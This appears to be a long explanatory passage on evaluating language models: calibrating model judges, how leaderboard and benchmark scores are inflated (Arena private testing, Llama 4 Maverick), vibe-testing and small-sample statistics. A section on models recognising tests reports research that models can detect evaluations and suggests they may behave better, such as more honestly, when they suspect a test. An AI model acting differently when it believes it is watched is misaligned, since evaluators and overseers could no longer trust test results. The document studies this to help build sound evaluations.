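An evaluator can find out how far to trust a judge by having people label a random subset of the comparisons without seeing the judge's verdicts. A second person should label some of the same items, because the judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret unless the evaluator knows how often people agree with each other. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), two groups of human graders agreed on the quality of 87% of solutions, while a model agreed with one of those groups on 67%. The model often found real mistakes but penalised them more harshly than the graders did.

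A model judge can agree with people on most answers and still make errors mostly in one direction. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the model and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers to legal questions, but the model passed only 62.1% of the answers, while the raters passed 72.0%.

Suppose the advice service's judge compares models A and B on 1,000 enquiries and chooses A in 60% of them. The service then asks 200 tenants, picked at random from the 1,000, which answer they prefer. (All the numbers are invented, and neither the judge nor the tenants may call a tie.)

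| | Judge chose A | Judge chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant chose A | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Tenant chose B | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the tenants on 140 of 200 comparisons, or 70%. A second person reads 50 of the same pairs and agrees with the tenant on 38, or 76%. The judge looks almost as good as a person, but its mistakes favour A.

Cohen's kappa, κ = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance), corrects agreement for chance. Two random choosers with these totals would agree half the time, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40. The treatment of ties also matters when comparing published figures. Norman and colleagues report 85% agreement for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench but a kappa of only 0.51, and they attribute the gap to chance. With three equally likely verdicts, however, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77, so the rest of the gap probably arises because the 85%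 leaves out ties.

To correct the win rate, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening:

corrected rate = (*p* + *q*_B − 1) / (*q*_A + *q*_B − 1).

Here *p* is the judge's raw rate for A, 0.60. The judge matched 80% of the tenants' choices of A and 60% of their choices of B, so *q*_A is 0.80 and *q*_B is 0.60. The corrected rate is 0.20/0.40, or 50%, so the judge's errors account for all of A's ten-point advantage over an even split.

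The interval has to include the uncertainty in *q*_A and *q*_B as well as in *p*:

SE = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/1,000 + (1 − 0.5)² × *q*_B(1 − *q*_B)/100 + 0.5² × *q*_A(1 − *q*_A)/100] / (*q*_A + *q*_B − 1) ≈ 0.088.

The result is 50 ± 17 points. The 200 tenants' choices alone give 50 ± 7, so the service would do better to ignore this judge. If the judge had matched 95% of both kinds of choice, the extra 800 comparisons would have narrowed the margin to about 5 points.

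The mathematics in Lee and colleagues' paper implies that, for two evenly matched models, a judge has to agree with people at least about 85% of the time before this correction beats the human labels alone, even if the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena votes was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, the much cheaper GPT-4.1 mini was good enough. Other corrections can give narrower intervals, but they can be biased if people prefer A more often in the labelled subset than in the full set. Choosing the subset at random largely avoids this bias.

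The evaluator should repeat the calibration whenever the judge or the judging prompt changes. Providers sometimes update a model without announcing it, so occasionally rerunning the labelled comparisons is worthwhile even if nothing seems to have changed. The service can reuse the tenants' 200 choices if it kept the answers they read. If the service replaces A or B with another model, it needs new labels, because the judge may favour the new model more or less than the old one.

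## How scores rise without a better model

A score can mislead even when the evaluator has counted every answer and vote correctly. A developer may test 30 versions of a model and publish the best result, train the model on questions like those in the test, or report only the benchmarks on which the model did well. Each of these practices is gaming if the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure doesn't. Gaming can happen without any intent to deceive, and the tenants' advice service could easily do it while trying out system prompts.

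### The best of many tries

Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants of a model, and each gets a rating with a standard error of 10 points. By chance, some ratings will be above the true value and some below. If the developer publishes only the highest rating, that rating will be about 15 points too high on average.

The expected excess is the standard error multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of variants. If the errors follow a bell curve, the factor is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best of 27 equally good variants would therefore look about 20 points better than it is. Most of the gain comes from the first few tries, and going from 27 to 50 adds only 2 or 3 points. Collecting 3,000 votes per variant would lower the standard error to about 6 points and the excess for the best of 27 to about 13.

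The same thing happens with benchmarks. On the small mathematics tests that Hochlehnert and colleagues studied, scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, so reporting the best of ten runs would add 8 to 23 points on average.

Suppose the advice service tries ten system prompts on its 500 questions, and all ten are equally good, with a true accuracy of 84%. The highest score will be about 85.3% on average. The excess is fairly small because all the prompts face the same questions, and their lucky answers tend to fall on the same ones. The remedy is to retest the winning prompt on questions that weren't used to choose it, such as the 100 that the service kept in reserve, and to report that second score.

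### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study, is largely about this kind of selection and criticises Arena for letting developers test models privately. Some of its researchers worked for Cohere, which makes chat models that Arena ranks and competes with the companies they criticised. Others came from Princeton, Stanford and several other institutions.

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. To find out who was doing this, the researchers collected random battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their origin, and some of Arena's own experimental models identified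 themselves as ChatGPT.

A developer could see the rating of each private variant, release the best one and leave the other ratings unpublished. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates the benefit with a simulation. Its summary box gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, but its main text and appendix give about 50 points for 20. The appendix explains only the second figure.

The researchers also ran a test on the real site, submitting the same model, Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, under two names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. Chance can therefore move a model several places, which a developer with many entries can exploit, but the result doesn't show that Arena's ratings are less reliable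 than their published margins suggest.

Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so one version probably did appeal more to voters.

### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of these findings. It correctly objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of ratings in their simulation, and that the spread determines the result. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires their ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and outsiders don't know how much Meta's variants differed.

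Arena estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would produce a gain of about 11 points, which would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. That is close to the 14 points that the calculation above gives for 50 identical variants, where the whole gain is luck. But developers usually test variants that differ. If the 50 variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest observed rating will be about 47 points above the average variant's true rating. About 43 of those points reflect a real difference in how much voters like the model, and the other 4 are luck that new votes would remove.

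Arena regards that larger part as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the votes measure. Private testing leads to better products if voters choose the variant with the most accurate and useful answers. But if they choose the one with the most emoji, the developer has picked the model best suited to Arena, and collecting more votes won't reveal the mistake.

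Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It also rejected a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard. It put the share at 40.9%, counting models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose licences are more restrictive.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Arena had favoured large companies. According to Arena, its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle. Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But some of Cohere's tests were for the study itself. Arena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy hadn't made this clear.

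In its first response, Arena stressed that it published a score only for the model a developer released. This stops a company from advertising one variant's rating and releasing another, but the company can still release whichever variant got the highest rating. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that the response didn't address this, and added that hiding the other scores deprives the public of useful information about how well developers are doing.

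### What Arena changed

A month after the study appeared, LMArena (2025) published a new policy that explicitly allowed every developer to test multiple variants. If a developer had tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised a public list of retired models, because the researchers had found 205 models that hardly appeared in battles any more, while only 47 were officially retired.

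A waiting period removes the effect of luck completely only if the site discards the old votes. If a rating is 14 points too high after 3,000 votes and the site adds 2,000 new ones, the rating will still be about 8 points too high.

By April 2026, the rule covered every model tested anonymously before release, regardless of how many variants were tested. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls such scores "preliminary" until the model has received "enough" new votes, without giving a number. Developers who want a score before the official release must confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the released version.

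Arena has not adopted the study's two main recommendations, which were to publish the scores of all tested variants and to cap their number, for example at three per developer. Arena's latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating is stable. It also promises to share only "portions" of the data, whereas in 2025 LMArena said it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard.

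### Llama 4 Maverick

The rule about identical models is a response to an episode in April 2025, when Meta submitted a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. It ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta released a different version of Maverick to the public, and when Arena tested that version, it came 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

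Meta had labelled the version it submitted to Arena as experimental and described it as "optimized for conversationality", but many people assumed that the ranking applied to the model they could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed the public version lacked the Arena version's expressive, emoji-filled answers.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles so that people could read the answers. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta was also accused of training on benchmark questions. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, called this "simply not true" (*If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying*, 2026).

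Voters genuinely preferred the experimental model's answers, but it was a mistake to treat their votes as evidence about another model with a similar name. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* links the second-place ranking to the 27 private tests, but nobody outside Meta knows how much of the result came from choosing among variants and how much from deliberately training one to please voters.

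### Training toward the test

A developer can also prepare a model for a test without seeing the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A company might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to its training data because customers look at MMLU scores. Unlike training on leaked test items, this breaks no rule, and the model may really get better at answering such questions. The scores become misleading when people compare the model with one that had less practice and conclude that the higher-scoring model knows more.

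*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* compared open models trained before and after November 2023. The newer models scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K than older ones trained with a similar amount of computing power. Every model then received the same extra training, on multiple-choice questions for MMLU and on mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' advantage largely disappeared, which suggests that most of it did not come from better ways of building models.

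The format of the questions mattered too. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible ending to a short description, newer models had no clear advantage in the usual format, which is scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the possible endings. An advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the test with lettered options, as in MMLU.

The proposed remedy is to give all models the same preparatory training before comparing them. This makes for a fairer comparison of their potential after further training. It is less useful to the advice service, which will use a model without retraining it. Outsiders also can't retrain a closed model unless its provider offers that service. An easier check is to ask the same questions in several formats and see whether one model's lead depends on the format.

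Arena's prompts are partly predictable, even though they change constantly and should therefore be harder to train for than a fixed benchmark. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Developers who run their own models receive every prompt that Arena sends to those models, so developers with more models on the site see more of its visitors' prompts.

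The researchers estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI's 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. They also reported that a single company's model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the startup Reka. The 34% figure is the highest of many daily rates, some based on only 100 battles, so it probably overstates the difference. Arena acknowledges showing the best models more often and says it does so to give visitors a better experience.

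To find out what access to the data is worth, the researchers trained three copies of a base model with 7 billion parameters. The copies differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena:

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rates are against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with GPT-4o as the judge. The study's widely quoted "112%" gain is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that Arena-Hard is a static test with a model judge, so the experiment can't show with certainty how people would vote. The objection is fair, although Arena-Hard's prompts did come from Arena's visitors.

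The researchers took the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. This is weak evidence, because training a model to converse can leave its exam scores almost unchanged, as it did with GPT-4. A set of open-ended questions from people who don't use Arena would have been a better control. If the Arena-trained models had done no better on those, the case for overfitting would be much stronger.

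### Choosing the setup and the results

A company that tests its model on twelve benchmarks can decide afterwards which five to put in its announcement. Suppose its model and a rival are equally good, so that each benchmark is a coin toss. The company's model will win at least five of the twelve 81% of the time, and the company can then publish a table in which its model wins every row, without misreporting any score.

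Companies have similar freedom in choosing the setup. A company can give its own model more attempts, more thinking time or a better harness, then copy a rival's score from a test that allowed none of these. One such decision can change a score by about 30 points, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. There is often a good argument for the higher-scoring setup, so the company may not feel it is doing anything wrong. Writing down the plan in advance also protects against this.

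Scores can also rise because the organiser changes the scoring rule. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a September 2026 change to the "steerability" score on its leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks with tools. The score had measured only whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. The new score counts every turn Arena can judge, which helps the newest models because they need fewer corrections.

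The new rule is probably better, but anyone who compared a model's August and October scores would see an improvement even though the model hadn't changed. Arena rightly announced the change and promised to publish recalculated scores.

People can manipulate a public vote by working out which anonymous model is which and voting for their favourite, so voting sites use measures such as bot detection and vote limits.

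### Models that recognise a test

A benchmark question often looks very different from a user's message. It may have four lettered options, contain exactly the information needed and require the answer in a special format. A model that can distinguish the two could behave differently on the benchmark than in ordinary use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) studied whether models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, a mix of both, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If one test and one real conversation were picked at random, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. Models have advanced considerably since then, so those of late 2026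 may well do better.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition unprompted. Where models do, the effect is likely to matter most in tests of behaviour. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested may be more honest than usual, which would inflate the result. The effect is probably smaller on factual questions, since a model can't supply knowledge it doesn't have, but it might look for a trap. The four options in the tenancy question suggest that the clause is trickier than it seems, which a tenant's message would not.

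To test whether a model scores higher when it recognizes a benchmark, an evaluator can rewrite 100 benchmark questions as ordinary messages, with the same facts and correct answers, and compare the two scores. Losing the answer options could also lower the score, so it helps to include a third version that removes the options but keeps the formal wording. The evaluator can also check the model's visible reasoning for remarks about being tested, though a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

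### Arena's customers

Arena began as a university project and is now a large business that sells evaluations to some of the companies it ranks. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), an announcement by Cooley, the law firm that advised it. Its annualised revenue was then about $30 million, less than a third of the figure Constantin reported in June.

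In October, Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) names Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors. Both have also invested in companies whose models Arena ranks, Lightspeed in Anthropic and Khosla in OpenAI.

The investment researchers at Sacra point out that Arena's growth depends on how actively AI companies test and release models. A strict cap on private variants would therefore probably cost Arena money. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies whose debt they rate pay for the ratings.

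Arena can make a reasonable case that it is neutral. It publishes the code that calculates its ratings and keeps a public record of changes. Once it starts testing a publicly released model, it doesn't let anyone stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end. When it first took outside investment, LMArena promised that it would "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space". It has a commercial reason to keep that promise, since companies would have little use for ratings that nobody trusted.

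*The Leaderboard Illusion* predates Arena's paid service and contains no evidence that anyone bought a better rating. The more plausible risk is that Arena keeps rules that apply to everyone but mainly benefit its largest customers. For example, few developers have 27 variants to test, though Arena allows any developer to test that many.

### Signs that an outsider can check

Most of these practices leave traces that a reader can look for without access to the model's training data or the developer's records. Each trace can also have an innocent explanation:

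| What to check | Possible sign of gaming | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model name on the leaderboard and in the product | The names differ, or the ranked model is "experimental" | The company renamed the model at release |
| The rating at launch and after several thousand new votes | It falls by more than the margin of error, while similar models hold steady | Visitors have started asking different questions |
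| The benchmarks in this announcement and the previous one | A test on which rivals now lead is missing | The test is saturated or has known faults |
| The notes under a table of results | The company's own model had more attempts, tools or thinking time | The rival model doesn't offer that setting |
| Scores on a newer test of the same skill | The model leads on the famous test and trails on the new one | The new test also measures something else |

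Readers can't see how many variants a developer tried before release, so it is worth asking. If the developer tried 27, and each variant's rating had a standard error of 10 points, luck would account for at most about 20 points of the winner's rating on average, and less if the variants really differed. Subtracting 20 points would erase a 7-point lead but still leave most of a 60-point lead.

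## Getting evidence from ad hoc prompts

Someone who can't find out how a developer got a model's benchmark score can still open two chat windows and try two models on their own work. These prompts are relevant to the evaluator, and developers are unlikely to have trained on them. But the evaluator often decides what counts as a good answer only while reading the responses.

### How people vibe-test

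*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers recruited on social media about how they test models with ad hoc prompts. Nearly all had a technical background, and 92% used AI every day. Of those who answered, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had used a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Both figures are probably lower among ordinary users, since people who test models are more likely to answer a survey about it.

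The volunteers mostly tried tasks from their own work and compared two models' answers side by side. When asked which criteria they used to judge answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% chose clarity and 41% chose how well the answer fitted into their work.

The team also collected 40 public comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They chose these for variety, so the collection can't show how common any habit is. In one comparison, the technology site Tom's Guide prompted the models for an explanation that used cooking to reach a non-technical audience, and the reviewer praised an answer as clear and intuitive. An engineer might have asked for something else, or preferred the more precise of the two answers. Itzhak and colleagues therefore define vibe-testing by two choices each person makes, what to ask and how to judge the reply, and people who choose differently can honestly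 reach opposite verdicts.

### The same exercise, worded for a beginner

Itzhak and colleagues then measured how much these choices matter. They took 100 short Python exercises from a version of MBPP with more thorough tests, and wrote profiles of four imaginary users, from a beginning student to an advanced developer. GPT-5.1 rewrote each exercise the way each user might ask for it. As a control, they also reworded the exercises neutrally, for example by adding "Perform the following task:" at the start.

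If only one model's code passed the exercise's tests, that model won. Otherwise, model judges decided which answer suited the user better. The table gives GPT-5.1's win rate over GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open-weight model from OpenAI:

| User | Original exercise | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
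| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

On the original exercises, GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code like a tutor. The judges thought a beginner would prefer GPT-OSS-20B's answers. When the prompt said the user was a beginner who wanted explanations, GPT-5.1 explained its code too. The original comparison therefore mainly reflected the models' default styles, which a user can change by adding a sentence to the prompt.

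Hardly any of this concerns correctness, because both models solved most of the exercises. When the team counted a tie for every exercise that both models solved, GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rose only from 2% to 10%.

The 77% also depends on which models do the rewriting and judging. The rate was 40% when Qwen3-32B rewrote the exercises and GPT-5.1 was no longer a judge. Itzhak and colleagues suspect that the change of judges lowered the rate, but the different rewriting must have mattered too. Even if GPT-5.1 had voted for itself every time, the other original judges would still have given it about 65%. Adding only one to three words, as in "Write a simple function", raised the rate to 16%.

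Six graduate students checked some of the judgments. On the original exercises, they agreed with each other 94% of the time and with the model judges about 90% of the time. On the rewritten exercises, those figures fell to 40% and 50%. Only eight of the 32 comparisons used rewritten exercises, and the students found the long answers exhausting to compare, so Itzhak and colleagues call this result inconclusive. Nobody has yet shown that real beginners share the judges' preference. The study also covers only single-turn programming exercises.

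Still, the neutral rewording changed so little that rewording alone can't explain the reversal. Someone who wants to know which model suits beginners should type questions the way beginners do, not paste them from a benchmark.

### Vicuna and the 90% claim

The results of an informal test can spread much further than its makers intended. In March 2023, the Vicuna Team (2023) announced Vicuna-13B, the chat model compared with LLaMA earlier, and reported that it had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In a note, the team described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific".

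The Vicuna team used GPT-4 to write 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as roleplay and estimation problems. They gave GPT-4 each question with two models' answers and had it score both out of ten. Over the 80 questions, ChatGPT received 693 points and Vicuna 638, or 92% as many.

That percentage is a poor measure of ability, as the team's other results show. Vicuna beat LLaMA-13B on more than 90% of the questions, yet LLaMA's total score was 513 to Vicuna's 694, which by the same calculation gives it 74% of Vicuna's quality. GPT-4 rarely gave very low scores, so even a poor model received a total far above zero.

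Vicuna's total also depended on its opponent:

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

A more informative result, further down the announcement, was that GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as good as ChatGPT's or better on 45% of the questions and preferred ChatGPT's on the other 55%. The usual biases of a model judge still affect these figures, and the team had noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging programming and mathematics.

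The questions were a reasonable start. They showed that a cheaply trained open model could hold a useful conversation, which was new at the time. Turning scores on 80 questions into a percentage of another model's quality was a mistake, because readers repeat a number like that without its caveats. The Vicuna Team itself asked for more rigorous evaluation.

### The pelican on a bicycle

A famous ad hoc prompt is "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture written as code that lists shapes and their positions. Simon Willison gave the prompt to 16 models in October 2024. He explained in *Pelicans on a bicycle* (2024) that he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle was in the training data.

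The first drawings were terrible. Later ones improved, and Willison found that models that drew better pelicans were mostly also more useful. Then the prompt became well known. A pelican on a bicycle appeared briefly in Google's I/O keynote in May 2025 (Willison, 2025), and readers kept asking whether developers were training for his test.

In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), Willison's main answer was that the labs would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican, he would ask it for other animals on other vehicles and see whether those were worse. Three months later, Google's Jeff Dean promoted Gemini 3.1 Pro with a video that showed a pelican on a bicycle, but also a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe driving a tiny car (Willison, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, 2026). The video thus included the kind of variations Willison had planned to use as a check.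 This suggests that at least some developers were preparing for the pelican task, though it doesn't mean Google cheated, since a model that can draw all these animals really is good at drawing them.

In April 2026, Willison preferred a pelican drawn by a 21-gigabyte Qwen model on his laptop to one drawn by Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7. Suspicious, he tried one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo on a unicycle, and again preferred Qwen's drawing. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* (Willison, 2026), he doubts that the Qwen model was more useful than Opus and concludes that the loose link between a model's pelican drawings and its usefulness had broken. He had only one or two drawings per model and knew which model had made each, so luck and taste may have determined the result. A month later, in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026),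 he said that the prompt had exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark.

In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) tested the suspicion for about $80. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts, ran each three times on seven models, and had a model judge rate the 1,008 drawings from 1 to 5. Pelicans on bicycles ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. Because some combinations are harder to draw than others, he used a regression to estimate whether any model did better on pelicans on bicycles than its other drawings predicted. The largest boost was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

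This is good evidence against an obvious trick, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones, because the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points. The regression also compares each model with the average of the seven, so it can't detect a boost they all shared. Training a model on SVG drawings in general would improve its results on all 48 combinations, and Castillo says he can't distinguish that from a model that is good at drawing.

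The prompt still reveals large differences between models. In November 2026, Willison compared three Gemini 4 models and found Carbon's pelicans best, Neon's next and Hydrogen's plainest. The Artificial Analysis index also put Hydrogen clearly last, with 54, but placed Neon slightly ahead of Carbon, 61 to 60. Most leading models now draw a decent pelican, so Willison has added a harder prompt, for an animation in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York.

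### From one bad answer to a failure rate

Ad hoc prompts are best used to find something worth measuring. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post advised walking, although the car has to be there. Their answers were enough to show that the failure existed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up in which only five of 53 models answered correctly every time.

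Many people concluded that chat models lack common sense. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 prompts built around unstated requirements like this one. When the requirement applied, the models got 84.2% right on average. They got 61.5% right when something had to be physically present, as with the car, and between 82% and 93% on the other types of requirement. The models did have a weakness, but it was narrower than a general lack of common sense.

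A correct answer can also be misleading. A model might say "drive" because it inferred that the car must be there, or because it usually recommends driving. So the researchers wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the requirement. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk. Claude Opus 4.6 was right essentially every time when the requirement applied, the best result of ten models. When the requirement was removed, the model still answered as if it applied 18% of the time, compared with 10% for people. Counting both versions moved it to fourth place. An evaluator who writes only trick questions will overrate a model that treats ordinary questions as tricks.

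The failure rate also depends on how the evaluator collects the prompts. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded each one with distracting numbers. They kept the prompts that a strong model failed. When it passed one, another model rewrote the prompt to disguise the trap better. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided only 44.5% of these traps. The tasks differ from those in the other study, but selection probably explains much of the gap between 44.5% and that study's near-perfect result. Wu and colleagues say their set exposes weaknesses but doesn't estimate how often they occur in everyday use, and the same is true of anyone's personal collection of embarrassing answers.

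A few prompts can reveal a failure or suggest a kind of problem that no benchmark covers. For example, some of OpenAI's testers felt that the flattering GPT-4o update was slightly off. A few prompts can also suggest a hypothesis, such as that a model gets vaguer when the user sounds upset. Estimating how often a behavior occurs, or ranking models, takes more prompts.

### What ten or twenty prompts can bear

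Suppose an evaluator compares models A and B on ten prompts and prefers A's answer on eight. If the models were equally good, each comparison would be a coin toss. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, of which 45 have eight heads, ten have nine and one has ten. The same numbers apply to tails, so the chance of a split at least this uneven is

2 × (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024 ≈ 0.11.

If two models are equally good, about one in nine people who compare them on ten prompts will see one of them win at least eight. Those people are more likely to post their result than people who saw a 5–5 draw. When model A beats model B on eight of ten prompts, the 95% Wilson interval for A's true win rate runs from 49% to 94%, so A may be far better than B or no better at all.

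Ten prompts are even worse at detecting a real difference. A model must win on at least nine of them for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. If A's true win rate is 70%, it will do that only 15% of the time.

A run without failures is easy to overrate too. Just as a model that succeeds 14% of the time can fail 20 times in a row, one that fails 14% of the time can pass 20 prompts in a row. For *n* independent prompts and a true failure rate *f*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean run still allows:

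*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same limit.

| Prompts | Wins needed to rule out equal models | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not possible (five wins give p ≈ 0.06) | 45% |
| 10 | 9 | 26% |
| 20 | 15 | 14% |
| 50 | 33 | 6% |
| 100 | 61 | 3% |

Bootstrapping doesn't make up for a small sample. If the sample has no failures, no resample will have any either, and the interval will have zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that bootstrap intervals perform poorly on small tests, and they recommend Bayesian or better-suited classical intervals.

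The table assumes different prompts, drawn at random from the kind of question that matters. Running one prompt 100 times gives strong evidence about that prompt but almost none about others. For example, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, given a short instruction to reason in fixed steps, answered the car wash question correctly in all 20 runs and then in 100 more, which the paper calls "perfect accuracy". The 100 runs are still consistent with a 3% failure rate, and they measure performance only on this question.

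The same experiment shows that setup also matters in informal tests. When the instruction was part of a longer system prompt like those used in real products, the model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one such prompt and 6 of 20 with another, and differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Turning private prompts into a small test

An evaluator can keep most of the advantages of ad hoc prompts and still get results that mean something. The tenants' advice service could do it like this:

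1. Draw prompts at random from real enquiries, not from memory, because people remember the strange ones. Remove personal details but keep the tenants' own wording, including the mistakes.
2. Write down what a good answer must contain before any model has answered. Li and colleagues fixed their rules for choosing scenarios before they queried a model. They later relaxed one rule, on how natural the scenarios sounded, but based the change only on human ratings and recorded it.
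3. Give some prompts a counterpart in which one changed fact reverses the right answer.
4. Hide the models' names. A colleague or a short program can shuffle the answers and label them. This isn't foolproof, since model families have recognisable styles. People abusing free trials of an AI product apparently used the pelican prompt to work out which model was behind it, according to Willison.
5. Run each prompt several times, with the system prompt that tenants will get. Start a new conversation each time and turn off any memory of earlier chats.
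6. Keep every result, including the empty ones. At its maximum setting, Claude Fable 5.2 spent 128,000 tokens thinking about Willison's pelican and returned no drawing. A tenant would count that as a failure. If the evaluator has to retry, they should record it, as Castillo did for 11 drawings.
7. Keep the prompts private, and hold a few in reserve. Every backup prompt that Willison publishes is one he can't use again.
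8. Add new prompts when a model fails in real use, but keep them separate from the random ones.

The last step can bias the comparison. Suppose the service uses model A, and A and B each fail on 20% of enquiries, mostly different ones (these numbers are invented). If the service adds ten enquiries that A got wrong, A scores zero on them and B scores about eight, so B looks far better although the models are equally good. The added prompts are useful for checking whether an old problem has returned, but only the randomly chosen prompts can show which model is better or how often each one fails.

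Twenty or thirty prompts are enough to start with. If each response takes two minutes to judge, running 30 prompts three times on each of two models produces six hours of judging. When time is short, cutting runs is better than cutting prompts, because repeated answers to the same prompt aren't independent.

### One prompt before and after

Here is how the service might change its usual question about the notice clause from the first example (the details are invented). The clause requires two months' written notice, which can't expire before the end of the sixth month.

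| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "What does this notice clause mean?" and the clause | "moved in 1 October but got a new job, need to be out end of January. its 10 November now, is that ok?" and the clause |
| What counts as good | It sounds clear and correct | It says that January is too early, gives 31 March as the earliest date, and says the tenant must give written notice by 31 January |
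| What counts as a failure | Not decided | It tells the tenant that January is fine |
| Counterpart | None | The same message with "1 August", where the end of January is fine if the tenant gives written notice by 30 November |
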